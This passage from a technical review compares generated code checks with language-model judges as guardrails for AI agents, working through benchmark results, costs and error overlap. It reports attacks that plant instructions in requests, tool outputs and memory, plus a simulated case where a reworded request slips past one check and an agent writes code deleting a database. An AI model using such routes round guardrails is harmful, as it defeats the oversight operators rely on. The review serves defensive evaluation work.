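One action can contain several tool calls, so blocking the whole action also discards harmless calls. VeriGuard scores 63.3% in the main comparison using the combined response in the last row. If it only blocks actions, it scores 38.1%, slightly worse than the judge.

The paper doesn't specify what happened after the judge found a violation. Its scores resemble those of VeriGuard with plain blocking:

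| Attack | VeriGuard, blocking only | Judge | VeriGuard, combined response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the user's request | 0.5% | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Instructions in a tool's output | 34.0% | 35.3% | 55.8% |
| Instructions in the agent's memory | 55.5% | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| Hidden trigger in the agent's planning | 62.3% | 66.3% | 77.7% |

The first row is the exception, but it may contain the mistake. The printed average of 40.2% is right only if the judge's score in that row is about 0.7%, almost the same as with blocking. The judge therefore probably blocked whole actions, in which case most of VeriGuard's lead comes from a better response to violations. A judge can also halt a single tool call and name the broken rule, so a fair comparison would have it respond the same way.

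Agents guarded by VeriGuard completed 69.0% of tasks under memory attacks, while the same agents completed 57.5% with no attack and no guardrail. Blocking attacks can't explain this improvement, but a request for a new plan might also help an agent that was struggling with its task.

### AGrail and the two GuardAgent benchmarks

Miculicich and colleagues also tested VeriGuard on GuardAgent's two benchmarks and quoted published results for other systems, including AGrail, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2025. AGrail keeps a growing memory of safety checks written in ordinary language and has a model judge whether an action passes them.

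| System and model | Hospital queries: accuracy | Web tasks: accuracy | Web tasks: precision | Web tasks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGrail, GPT-4o | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| VeriGuard, GPT-4o | 100% | 95.1% | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| VeriGuard, GPT-4.1 | 100% | 96.2% | 91.2% | 100% |
| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

The hospital queries suit a program because they need only a set comparison. VeriGuard made no errors there, while GuardAgent, running on an older model, made four. The web tasks also require a model to recognise which rule applies. AGrail did better on these tasks, mainly because VeriGuard raised more false alarms. But VeriGuard caught slightly more violations, which the researchers argue matters more for security.

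AGrail's lead doesn't show that judging beats code on web tasks either. Miculicich and colleagues suspect that AGrail's memory of earlier checks helped, and a code-based system could have a memory too. They also took AGrail's figures from its own paper instead of running both systems under the same conditions. Some of the accuracies don't correspond to a whole number of the benchmark's 200 tasks, so the systems may not have been tested on the same cases.

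### Checks compared with a policy in the prompt

Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks they had written for the airline, in-car and medical policies. The full policy was in the agent's instructions in both cases, and a language model played the user. In one additional set of medical tasks, the user tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one violation when the checks were off, and the share of tasks the agent completed:

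| Tasks | Model | Violations without checks | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user (50) | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

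With the checks on, there were no violations in any row. This follows from how the researchers counted. In simplified form, the experiment works like this:

```python
verdict = check(tool_call)
if verdict == "deny" and checks_on:
    block(tool_call)
elif verdict == "deny":
    violations += 1
```

The program reaches the last line only if the checks are off. With the checks on, the count would be zero even if a check implemented the policy incorrectly, so it can't measure how well the checks match the policy. The violations counted without checks are informative because they show how often an agent attempts something the checks would have blocked.

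Those figures are partly guesswork. Some checks need an argument that the original tool doesn't have, such as the user's ID for cancelling a ticket. To find out whether a call broke the rule, the researchers paused the agent, returned it to the point before the call and asked it again with a version of the tool that takes the extra argument. If the agent couldn't supply that argument, they counted a violation, although the call might have been harmless. If the agent kept making a different call, they recorded the result as unknown, which happened in another 10% of GPT-5's airline tasks.

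The in-car benchmark has its own policy score, which relies partly on a model judge and also covers rules that the checks don't. That score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. The increase is better evidence that the checks improved compliance, since the score doesn't depend on the checks.

Agents completed more tasks with guardrails, although a common worry is that guardrails stop agents from doing their job. The gains on the in-car and medical tasks are too large to be due to chance. On the airline tasks, the gains are six tasks with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5, which chance could explain. Hong and colleagues read the conversations and suggest that a blocked call helps because the agent gets an error message and another attempt, when it would otherwise have finished with the wrong result.

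The experiment had no separate model judge, so it shows only that checks beat instructions in a prompt. A judge that blocked the same calls and returned the same error messages might have produced similar gains.

### Programs that judge the quality of text

Guardrails for chat replies have to assess text, a task on which researchers have compared programs with model judges more directly. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) introduced PAJAMA, which chooses the better of two answers to a question. GPT-4o wrote 52 scoring programs for qualities such as structure, readability and relevance. A statistical method then estimated each program's reliability from its agreement with the others, and combined their votes. Some programs called small trained models to assess factuality or safety, so the verdict didn't come from code alone.

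The researchers trained one small model on the programs' verdicts and another on verdicts from GPT models. On two sets of new examples, the first was 73% and 63% accurate, compared with 83% and 74% for the second. But generating the programs cost about five cents, while having GPT-4o label the training data would cost an estimated $133 to $300.

The 2026 version of PAJAMA, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the programs, uses only ordinary code. Huang and colleagues compared its direct verdicts with those of judges on five collections of answer pairs, where guessing would be right half the time:

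| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs per second |
|---|---|---|
| PAJAMA (8 to 21 programs) | 78.1% | 439 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.8% | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 85.7% | 0.1 |

The programs were as accurate as a 13-billion-parameter open model from November 2024 but much less accurate than better judges. GPT-4 supplied the answers treated as correct for two of the five collections, so accuracy on those two measures agreement with another model's judgement.

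These programs can only measure outward signs of quality. A program for factual accuracy, for example, can count dates, names and cautious phrases, but can't check whether a date is right. The clinic could write a program for rule C (no false hope) that looks for words such as "may" and "often", but the reply "This may often cure you completely" would score well even though it gives false hope.

**Bias.** Judges can favour an answer because it comes first, contains emojis or cites a source that doesn't exist. Programs seem immune to the order of the answers, since they score each one separately. Yet when the researchers swapped the answers in 2025, PAJAMA changed about 14% of its verdicts. The rule for turning two scores into a vote is a likely cause:

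```python
vote = 1 if score(first) > score(second) else -1
```

If both answers get the same score, the program votes for whichever comes second. In the 2026 version, a program abstains on ties, and swapping the order of the answers no longer changed any verdicts.

For other biases, the programs' advantage shrank between the two versions. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that an answer with an added superficial feature won 20% of the time with PAJAMA and 44% with Qwen2.5-14B. The 2026 version added a fourth feature (padding) and used different programs, and the figures were 40% with PAJAMA and 25% with Qwen2.5-14B. The answers in each pair were of equal quality, so a judge that ignored the feature would choose the altered answer about half the time. A very low figure can mean a judge penalises the feature, which is desirable for invented citations but less so for bullet points.

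PAJAMA still changed its verdict less often than Qwen2.5-14B when the researchers added such a feature or swapped the answers (12% of cases compared with 16%). PAJAMA's rate fell to 8% after a coding agent edited the programs to stop rewarding lists, headings and similar features.

Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, tested programs on the narrower task of grading how well a document answers a search query. Their system, ExecJudges, has Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs for each query and averages their grades. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for the organisation's name and for a sentence that contains both a word for founding and the year 1865 or 1878.

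The researchers measured agreement with trained human assessors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They compared the programs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge, both without graded examples for the query and with 16 of them:

| Collection | Programs | Judge | Programs, 16 examples | Judge, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages, 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
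| Short passages, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| News articles | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Research papers on COVID-19 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

On short passages, the programs did about as well as a strong judge from the same year, and better when both had examples. They did worse on long documents with detailed conditions for relevance. The researchers suspect that examples help programs more because the model turns them into explicit rules, which the programs apply to every document in the same way. However, the researchers used known grades to choose examples that represented each grade well, which someone who starts without any grades can't do.

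Two of the errors show how the methods differ. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage explains that anything in a wall that isn't insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold. The human assessor and the judge marked it relevant, but all the programs rejected it because they searched for phrases such as "cold bridge" and "thermal bridge", which the passage doesn't contain. For "what is the name of a baby nurse", a passage says the name Fatima means "baby's nurse". The judge accepted it, while the programs correctly rejected it.

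These results suggest that programs can replace a judge for some questions about text if a strong model writes a separate program for each narrow question. The researchers also had a model write a single program for all queries, but that program's agreement with the assessors was close to zero.

### PolicyGuard and the need to read the conversation

A judge has a clearer advantage when the verdict depends on what people said earlier. Suppose the clinic's assistant may cancel an appointment only after the patient has confirmed. The call `cancel_appointment(4711)` looks the same whether or not the patient confirmed. If patients have confirmed in 70% of cases, a check that receives only the call does best by allowing every cancellation, and it is still wrong 30% of the time. Better code or better reasoning can't lower that error rate without more information.

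*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a judge that reads the whole conversation before every tool call that changes data. The judge also receives the policy and a checklist that a model wrote beforehand for that tool, and it marks each requirement as met or not met. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent what is missing, such as the required offer of travel insurance before booking.

The researchers compared this judge with ToolGuard's generated checks on 50 airline tasks. In 24 of them, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and in the other 26 the agent has to make a permitted change. Each agent attempted every task four times, and the table counts the tasks that succeeded all four times:

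| Agent | Guardrail | Forbidden requests (24) | Permitted changes (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18 | 5 |
| | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 |
| | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 |
| | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 |

Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard only on forbidden requests, where it helped. This comparison also includes permitted changes, so it measures the harm from false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding ToolGuard meant that the agent handled one more forbidden request correctly but completed eight fewer permitted changes. PolicyGuard handled all the forbidden requests correctly without reducing the number of permitted changes. The improvement over no guardrail is statistically sound for the three agents together, but for individual agents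 some of it could be due to chance.

To find out why the judge did better, the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of the judge that had no checklist. With GPT-5.4, this version had let the agent succeed in 26% of its attempts at permitted changes when it could see the conversation. Without the conversation, it blocked every change, so the agent succeeded in none of 104 attempts.

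So a judge that can't see the conversation has no advantage over a program that can't see it. PolicyGuard's lead over ToolGuard reflects the information it receives and the advice it gives the agent, as well as its use of a model for the verdict. A program could enforce the clinic's confirmation rule if the assistant displayed a button and recorded the click, which is the user confirmation that Hong and colleagues recommend. A button won't work for some other rules about a conversation, such as one that requires the agent to explain the alternatives properly.

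The checklist also seems to help. A judge given only the policy and the conversation improved overall success by 2 percentage points with each agent, and adding the checklist raised the improvement to between 6 and 12 points. Breaking a policy into individual requirements in advance, as a write-once system does, may therefore help a judge too.

### Time and money

The cost of a verdict depends mostly on how many model calls it needs at run time:

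| System | What gives the verdict | Model calls per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | A new program | At least 2, for the plan and the program |
| VeriGuard | A stored program | At least 1, to extract the facts |
| PolicyGuard | A judge | 1 |
| ToolGuard | A stored program | 0 |

GuardAgent therefore can't use fewer model calls than a judge. VeriGuard can save money only if extraction is cheaper than judging, for example because a smaller model can do the extraction.

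If the check needs no model at run time, it pays for itself after a certain number of outputs. Let *W* be the cost of having a model write the check, *R* the cost of human review, *j* the cost of one verdict by the judge and *e* the cost of extraction for one output. The check becomes cheaper after

*N* = (*W* + *R*) / (*j* − *e*)

outputs. Suppose the clinic pays $0.50 for writing the check and a judge would cost $0.002 per reply. Without extraction costs or review, the check pays off after 250 replies. If an engineer spends an hour reviewing it for $100, that becomes 50,250 replies. If extraction also costs $0.0015 per reply, it becomes 201,000.

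Agichtein and colleagues measured a break-even point at October 2026 prices. For most collections, writing the programs cost between $0.17 and $0.49 per query, and the programs became cheaper than the judge at about 200 to 350 documents. This calculation includes no human review. On the other hand, their judge graded up to 100 passages in one request, while a guardrail has to judge each reply as it arrives and send the policy every time. A judge used this way would cost more per verdict, so the programs would pay off sooner.

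Programs are also much faster. ExecJudges grades a passage in two to four milliseconds, although writing the programs takes a minute or more per query. A model judge adds the time of a full model call to a patient's wait for a reply. Yu and colleagues measured a 74% slowdown from a verifier that reads the dialogue. PolicyGuard limits the delay by not checking calls that only read data, but a guardrail for rule A would have to check every reply.

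### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

Stronger agents break fewer rules even without a guardrail. In the airline tests by Hong and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%, leaving fewer violations for either kind of guardrail to prevent. Judges have also improved. GPT-4 as a judge caught 65 of the 100 violations in GuardAgent's web tasks, while AGrail's judging with GPT-4o caught 98%, although AGrail's memory may account for part of the difference.

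But stronger models also write better programs. When Huang and colleagues used the older GPT-4o instead of Claude Opus 4.6 to write PAJAMA's programs, accuracy fell from 89% to 82% on one collection and from 81% to 73% on another. Agichtein and colleagues found a larger effect. On the 2021 passages, programs written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, reached an agreement of 0.34 with human assessors, compared with 0.65 for programs written by Claude Opus 5.5. Better models could therefore improve both methods without changing which is more accurate.

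More capable models will probably help judges most with rules like C, where the hard part is understanding the reply. For a rule like B, a judge can at best match a correct program, which makes no mistakes as long as its inputs are right.

It is also hard to show by testing that a judge is as reliable as a generated check. PolicyGuard made no mistakes on forbidden requests in 96 attempts with each agent. Even if those attempts were independent, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. To show that a judge fails less than once in 10,000 forbidden requests, the clinic would need about 30,000 independent tests with no failures, and it would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model or the prompt. An engineer can read two lines of code in `check_rule_b` and see that they deny every nurse's request for the diagnosis table.

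## New wording, new rules and new systems

A guardrail generalises if it stays accurate when something changes that nobody prepared it for. Four different things can change, and neither method is ahead on all of them:

| What changes | Example at the clinic | Which starts ahead | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of outputs | The assistant writes "gone for good" instead of "cured" | The judge, for rules about text | It can recognise a meaning in words that nobody listed |
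| The rules | The clinic forbids the assistant to recommend a particular pharmacy | The judge | It needs one more sentence in its prompt, while a check needs a new program |
| The target system | A new records system names its tables differently | The judge | It may understand an unfamiliar log, while a check needs new extraction |
| The underlying model | The assistant switches to a newer language model | A write-once check | The program stays the same and receives the same kind of tool calls |

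The judge loses its advantage with new wording when a rule concerns tool calls. Patients can ask to cancel an appointment in many ways, but the assistant always has to make a call like `cancel_appointment(4711)`, and the check examines only that call. If a model extracts facts from the patients' messages for the check, the check handles new wording as well as that model does.

GuardAgent shares the judge's advantage with new rules, because its model reads the policy again for every output.

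### A records system with other table names

Suppose the clinic's new records system keeps diagnoses in a table called `conditions` and medication in one called `prescriptions`. Of the two programs for rule B (no diagnosis records for nursing staff), `check_rule_b` allows a nurse's request for `conditions` and `check_access` denies it, as they did with `problem_list`. But `check_access` also denies a physician's request for `conditions`.

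The clinic can repair this in the extraction step:

```python
NAMES = {"conditions": "diagnosis", "prescriptions": "medication"}
needed = {NAMES.get(table, table) for table in tables}
```

The code uses a list to translate the new names into the old ones, so the program for the rule can stay the same. A judge might recognise `conditions` as diagnosis records without the list, but the clinic would have to test that.

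Some judges work with several target systems. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one in production that keeps its false-block rate below 1% and its false-allow rate below 2% across various agents. Its developers tested it against malicious users and requests outside an agent's domain, so the figures may not apply to access rules.

### What GuardAgent needs for a new system

GuardAgent has protected both a hospital assistant and a web agent, but Xiang and colleagues had to prepare it for each. For the web agent, they had to supply a separate description, policy, set of worked examples and toolbox function. Two of their tests show how much GuardAgent depends on this preparation.

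The first is the test without the toolbox and stored examples, in which some programs crashed. GPT-4 either defined the missing function or wrote out the comparison step by step, and accuracy on the hospital queries fell from 98.7% to 90.8%. Xiang and colleagues see this as evidence that GuardAgent can adapt to new requests. But the GPT-4 judge, which needs no functions, scored 97.5% on the same queries, or 21 more correct verdicts. A worked example gave the judge some advantage. Still, an operator who has no functions for a newly connected system might do better with a judge, at least with a model as old as GPT-4.

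The test also changed less than a new system would. It kept the same policy, roles and tables, and still gave the model a written plan for each query.

In the other test, GuardAgent retrieved the least similar past cases from its memory instead of the most similar. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.1% on the hospital queries, a difference of two cases. On the web tasks, the paper reports a fall from 90% to 84%, but the 84% conflicts with the precision of 100% and recall of 79% printed next to it. Those two figures imply no false alarms and 21 misses in 200 tasks, so accuracy would be 89.5%, one case worse than before.

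Having an example seems to matter more for GuardAgent than having a closely matching one. But the researchers started a separate memory for each benchmark, so even the least similar example showed the right kind of task and the right function to call. They did not try hospital examples on web tasks, which would have been a real test of moving GuardAgent to a new system.

### When GPT-4 chose to write code

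Xiang and colleagues also removed every instruction about writing code, so GPT-4 could check a hospital query with or without it. GPT-4 wrote a program in 68% of cases. The list of permissions looked like a data file, which might have suggested code, so the researchers rewrote it as ordinary sentences, and the share fell to 62%. They conclude that language models have an intrinsic tendency to use code as a precise method for guardrails, and that this supports GuardAgent's design.

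GPT-4's tendency to choose code is weak support for the method, because how often a model chooses a method doesn't show how well it works. Most of these programs did not run, and the paper doesn't report whether GPT-4's verdicts were better when it chose code. The input also still contained a strong hint, since the hospital agent's log includes the agent's own Python code, and a model that has just read Python may continue in Python.

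A better test would have GPT-4 check every query both ways and compare the verdicts. The main experiment comes closer to that, and in it GuardAgent's lead over the judge was four queries out of 316.

### A new model in the guardrail or in the agent

Replacing the model inside a guardrail can change its verdicts even if the policy stays the same. Xiang and colleagues ran GuardAgent and the judge on the same four models and measured their accuracy:

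| Model in the guardrail | GuardAgent, hospital | Judge, hospital | GuardAgent, web | Judge, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 98.4% | 92.1% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 98.4% | 92.7% | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 99.1% | 98.4% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |

GuardAgent's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point on the hospital queries, while the judge's varied by more than six. On the web tasks, where the model must first recognise which rule applies, GuardAgent's accuracy varied more than the judge's. Writing code therefore made the results steadier only on the hospital queries, where the model had little to recognise.

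The judge's weakness at explaining hospital violations also depended on the model. It explained 41.4% of them correctly with Llama 3 and 91.4% with Llama 3.3.

A write-once check avoids this variation if ordinary code extracts its facts, because no model is involved in the verdict. It should also keep working when the agent's model changes. Bhat and colleagues tested this by using the same telecom checks with three agents. The agent received all the customer's information at the start in one setting, and had to work with a simulated customer through dialogue in the other.

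| Agent's model | Information given: no checks | Information given: checks | Dialogue: no checks | Dialogue: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 32.2% | 87.7% | 24.6% | 55.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 84.3% | 37.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 71.5% | 94.7% | 44.5% | 59.4% |

The same checks improved every agent's score without any changes. A tool call that adds 2 GB to a customer's plan has the same name and arguments whichever model writes it. The weakest agent gained the most, probably because it made more of the mistakes that the checks catch. Part of the gain came from a small model that lists the tool calls each task needs, so the figures don't measure the effect of code alone.

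All three agents had the same tools and policy, so their results are evidence about new models, not new systems. Bhat and colleagues had to build other checks for a travel-booking benchmark that had no policy document, and these raised GPT-5.4's score only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

### A vague policy for many kinds of agent

AgentSafetyBench covers many environments and tools with one list of general failures to avoid. Bhat and colleagues' checks for it made the agent less helpful on tasks that it could complete safely. That loss can be compared with the loss on tasks that it could not complete safely:

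| Checks in use | Safety score | Helpfulness on safe tasks | Helpfulness on unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.75% | 98.24% | 72.32% |
| From the policy | 58.34% | 95.38% | 64.74% |
| From the policy and the user's request | 72.31% | 89.26% | 59.20% |

(The paper's text credits the policy checks with a safety gain of 13.24 percentage points, but its table gives the 9.59 points shown here.)

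Ideally, checks would lower helpfulness only on unsafe tasks. The policy checks lowered it by 7.6 points on unsafe tasks and 2.9 points on safe ones. The extra checks based on the user's request raised the safety score by 14 points, but they lowered helpfulness about equally on both kinds of task, by another 5.5 points on unsafe tasks and 6.1 on safe ones.

A program has to fix the meaning of a vague term such as "necessary information" in advance, while a judge could interpret it case by case. Bhat and colleagues did not test a judge on this benchmark, so it is unclear whether one would have blocked less.

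### Models that apply any policy at run time

Some developers train a model to apply whatever policy it receives. A traditional safety classifier is instead trained on thousands of labelled examples and never receives the policy, so its developers have to retrain it whenever the policy changes. Models built to detect general kinds of harm also do badly on specific new rules. When Xiang and colleagues tested one of these models, Llama Guard, it caught only 5 of the 162 hospital violations and 2 of the 100 web violations.

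gpt-oss-safeguard, the judge in the first section's example, receives the policy with every request. It is an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool on labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching the judgements of human experts, so that it would learn how a policy leads to a verdict. OpenAI recommends the approach for harms that change quickly, for subtle subjects, and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier.

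The approach has several limits. It can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples. Reasoning about a policy takes a lot of computation, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's product launches. According to the OpenAI user guide, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) seem to work best, and adding more policies to the prompt slightly lowers accuracy. The model's written reasoning can also misstate the policy.

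OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with several others. In an internal test, each model had to apply several policies to a text at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on two public collections:

| Model | Right under all policies | OpenAI moderation set (2022) | ToxicChat |
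|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column looks low partly because OpenAI counted a text as correct only if the model was right on every policy. If a text had five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score only 47%. The last two rows show the models before the extra training, which raised their scores in every column.

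These scores don't establish how well the models handle new policies. OpenAI states that reasoning helps them generalise to newly written policies, but doesn't specify in the report whether the test policies were new to them. OpenAI used its own internal policies for the 2022 collection and a short prompt adapted from some of them for ToxicChat. A clinic's policy might be less familiar to the models and produce lower scores.

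OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces a set of ready-made prompts for the model, released in March 2026. Other groups have worked on the limits of speed and policy length. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree that the operator can edit. Its model first selects the policy that applies and then judges the content against it. A separate part of the system, which decides whether an agent may act, took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a fine-tuned judge. The researchers observed no policy violations with either. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) is less flexible. With each request, the operator can choose which categories of harm to detect and how sensitive the detection should be, but cannot use these settings to write a rule like B in their own words.

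### Testing whether a judge follows a new rule

A judge can score well by flagging whatever looks harmful instead of closely following the policy. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by taking outputs that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy while keeping the others. The outputs then complied, so the correct verdict became "safe".

Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for guardrails, did so in only 36%. Its training may have taught it what violations usually look like but made it less attentive to the specific policy it is given. Larger models might do better.

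A generated check passes this test easily. If the clinic drops rule A and removes `check_rule_a`, no program blocks "guaranteed" any more unless another rule also bans the word.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It pairs two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and a model gets credit only if it is right both times. Part of the test uses policy definitions that did not appear in training. The clinic could pair rules for text in the same way. For example, "There is no cure for asthma" breaks rule A but complies with a rule that bans only promises of a cure. A judge that flags every reply about cures would be right under rule A but wrong under the second rule, so it would get no credit for the pair.

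### Cases that nobody foresaw

Critics often object that generated checks cover only the cases their author foresaw. Defenders can reply that a judge handles many unforeseen cases, but nobody can list in advance which cases it will get wrong.

The objection is weaker for rules about tools and data, because a program can detect that something is new. `check_access` already denies any unlisted table, and it could also alert an engineer. The check's author only has to foresee that new tables will appear, not what they will contain. The meaning of an existing table can still change without notice, for instance if staff start writing diagnoses in a comments field.

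The objection is much stronger for rules about the meaning of a reply, because the clinic can't list every way to promise a cure, and it gets no warning when the word list misses one.

The clinic can also learn something about a judge's coverage by testing the judge. If it catches all of 300 reworded promises of a cure, its true miss rate for promises like those is probably below 1%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of wording in the sample, so the people who write the test sentences also have to anticipate how a promise might be worded. If they miss a kind of wording, the judge may still recognise it, while a word list will catch it only if it happens to contain a listed term. For promises of a cure, a judge's broad but uncertain coverage is therefore more useful than a program's narrow coverage. That breadth adds little for rule B, where the clinic can list every table.

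## Using generated checks and model judges together

An operator doesn't have to choose one method for a whole policy. A program and a model judge can work together in three ways:

| Arrangement | How it works | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Split rules | Each rule goes either to a program or to a judge | Programs check rules A (forbidden words) and B (no diagnosis records for nursing staff), and a judge checks rule C (no false hope) |
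| Double check | A program and a judge both examine every output | The word list and a judge both look for promises of a cure |
| Narrow question | A program follows fixed steps and asks a model one question along the way | If a reply contains a listed word, the program asks a model whether the reply promises a cure |

Splitting the rules is the easiest arrangement to set up, and the clinic can trace each wrong verdict to one component. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code supports this by letting developers run ordinary programs at fixed points in the agent's work and use a model for decisions that need judgement. But splitting the rules leaves each one with only one guardrail, so nothing else catches what the judge misses under rule C.

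The narrow question can reduce the word list's false alarms, if the clinic cares about promises and not about the words themselves:

```python
def check_promise(reply):
    if not re.search(FORBIDDEN, reply, re.IGNORECASE):
        return "allow"
    answer = ask_model("Does this reply promise the patient a cure?", reply)
    return "allow" if answer == "no" else "deny"
```

In the earlier invented example, the list flagged 50 of 1,000 replies, and 30 of those 50 really promised a cure. If the program sends only flagged replies to the model, it calls the model 50 times instead of 1,000. If the model answers correctly nine times out of ten, the combined check blocks 27 real promises and 2 harmless replies, so precision rises from 60% to 93%. Recall falls from 75% to 68% because the model wrongly clears 3 promises. The 10 promises without a listed word are still missed because the program never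 sends them to the model.

The same design works for tool calls. Before the assistant cancels appointment 4711, a program could use a model only to judge whether the patient confirmed that cancellation, and get all other information from the database.

### The arithmetic of a double check

Suppose a program catches 90% of violations and flags 1% of compliant outputs, while a judge catches 80% and flags 5%. The guardrail can block an output when either of them flags it, or only when both do. If their errors are independent, the rates are:

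| | Violations caught | Compliant outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 98% | 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95% |
| Both flag | 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% |

For 10,000 outputs, of which 200 break the policy, that gives:

| The guardrail blocks when | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program flags | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| The judge flags | 160 | 490 | 25% |
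| Either flags | 196 | 583 | 25% |
| Both flag | 144 | 5 | 97% |

Blocking an output when either the program or the model judge flags it catches 16 more violations than the program alone, but it also blocks 485 more compliant outputs, about 30 for each extra violation caught. That might be worthwhile to prevent a disclosure of patient records, but hardly to prevent a stray use of the word "guaranteed".

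The clinic could also block an output when both the check and the judge flag it, and send it to a person when only one does. The person would have to read 630 outputs, 52 of them violations.

The two ways of blocking also differ in how often the clinic has to run the judge. If both have to flag an output, the clinic can run the program first and then run the judge on only the 278 outputs that the program flags. If one flag is enough, the clinic has to run the judge on the 9,722 outputs that the program doesn't flag.

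Combining two guardrails doesn't always help. On the hospital queries, GuardAgent's only errors were misses and the GPT-4 judge's only errors were false alarms. Blocking when either one flagged a query would have given the same results as the judge alone, and blocking only when both did would have given the same results as GuardAgent alone.

### Why the errors overlap

Real errors are rarely independent, because a program and a judge share several sources of error:

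- They apply the same policy. If it forgets student nurses, both let them see diagnoses.
- They may receive the same facts. If the login system reports a nurse as a physician, both are wrong.
- Some cases are hard for both. "You'll be back to your old self in no time" contains no listed word, and a judge may read it as ordinary encouragement.
- The same model may have written the program and given the judge's verdict, so it can misread a rule the same way twice.

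If ρ is the correlation between the program's misses and the judge's, the probability that both miss a violation is

0.10 × 0.20 + ρ√(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.02 + 0.12ρ.

The same kind of formula applies to false alarms. The table compares independent errors with an invented correlation of 0.3 and with complete overlap, where the judge misses every violation that the program misses and flags every compliant output that the program flags:

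| | Independent | ρ = 0.3 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags: violations caught | 98% | 94.4% | 90% |
| Either flags: false-alarm rate | 5.95% | 5.3% | 5% |
| Both flag: violations caught | 72% | 75.6% | 80% |
| Both flag: false-alarm rate | 0.05% | 0.7% | 1% |

With complete overlap, adding the judge to the program catches no extra violations and only adds false alarms. When both must flag an output, even an overlap of 0.3 raises the number of false alarms from about 5 to 69 in 9,800 compliant outputs.

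In Habib and colleagues' study of translation errors, their system missed 5 of 31 errors with one model as judge and 7 with a model from another family. It missed four of the same errors with both judges, compared with about one expected if the misses had been independent.

Errors overlap less when the checks examine different things. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an office agent built at IBM. One check reads the user's request and blocks "delete every contact in CRM", a customer database. In a simulated attack, a reworded request gets past this check, and the agent writes code to delete a database. Another check scans that code for risky tool calls and pauses until a person approves. Rewording the request doesn't evade this second check, because the code still has to call the tool. The demonstration shows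 how the design works but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

### ShieldAgent gives each rule a weight

Blocking on any flag treats every rule as equally trustworthy. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, instead give each rule a weight and combine the weights into a probability that an action is safe. Before deployment, their system processes the policy documents in five steps, using GPT-4o for the language work:

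1. Copy out each policy with its definitions, scope and source.
2. Translate it into rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at each step of an agent's run.
3. Rewrite vague rules and merge duplicates, after which experts may correct the result.
4. Link each action, such as deleting data, to the rules that concern it.
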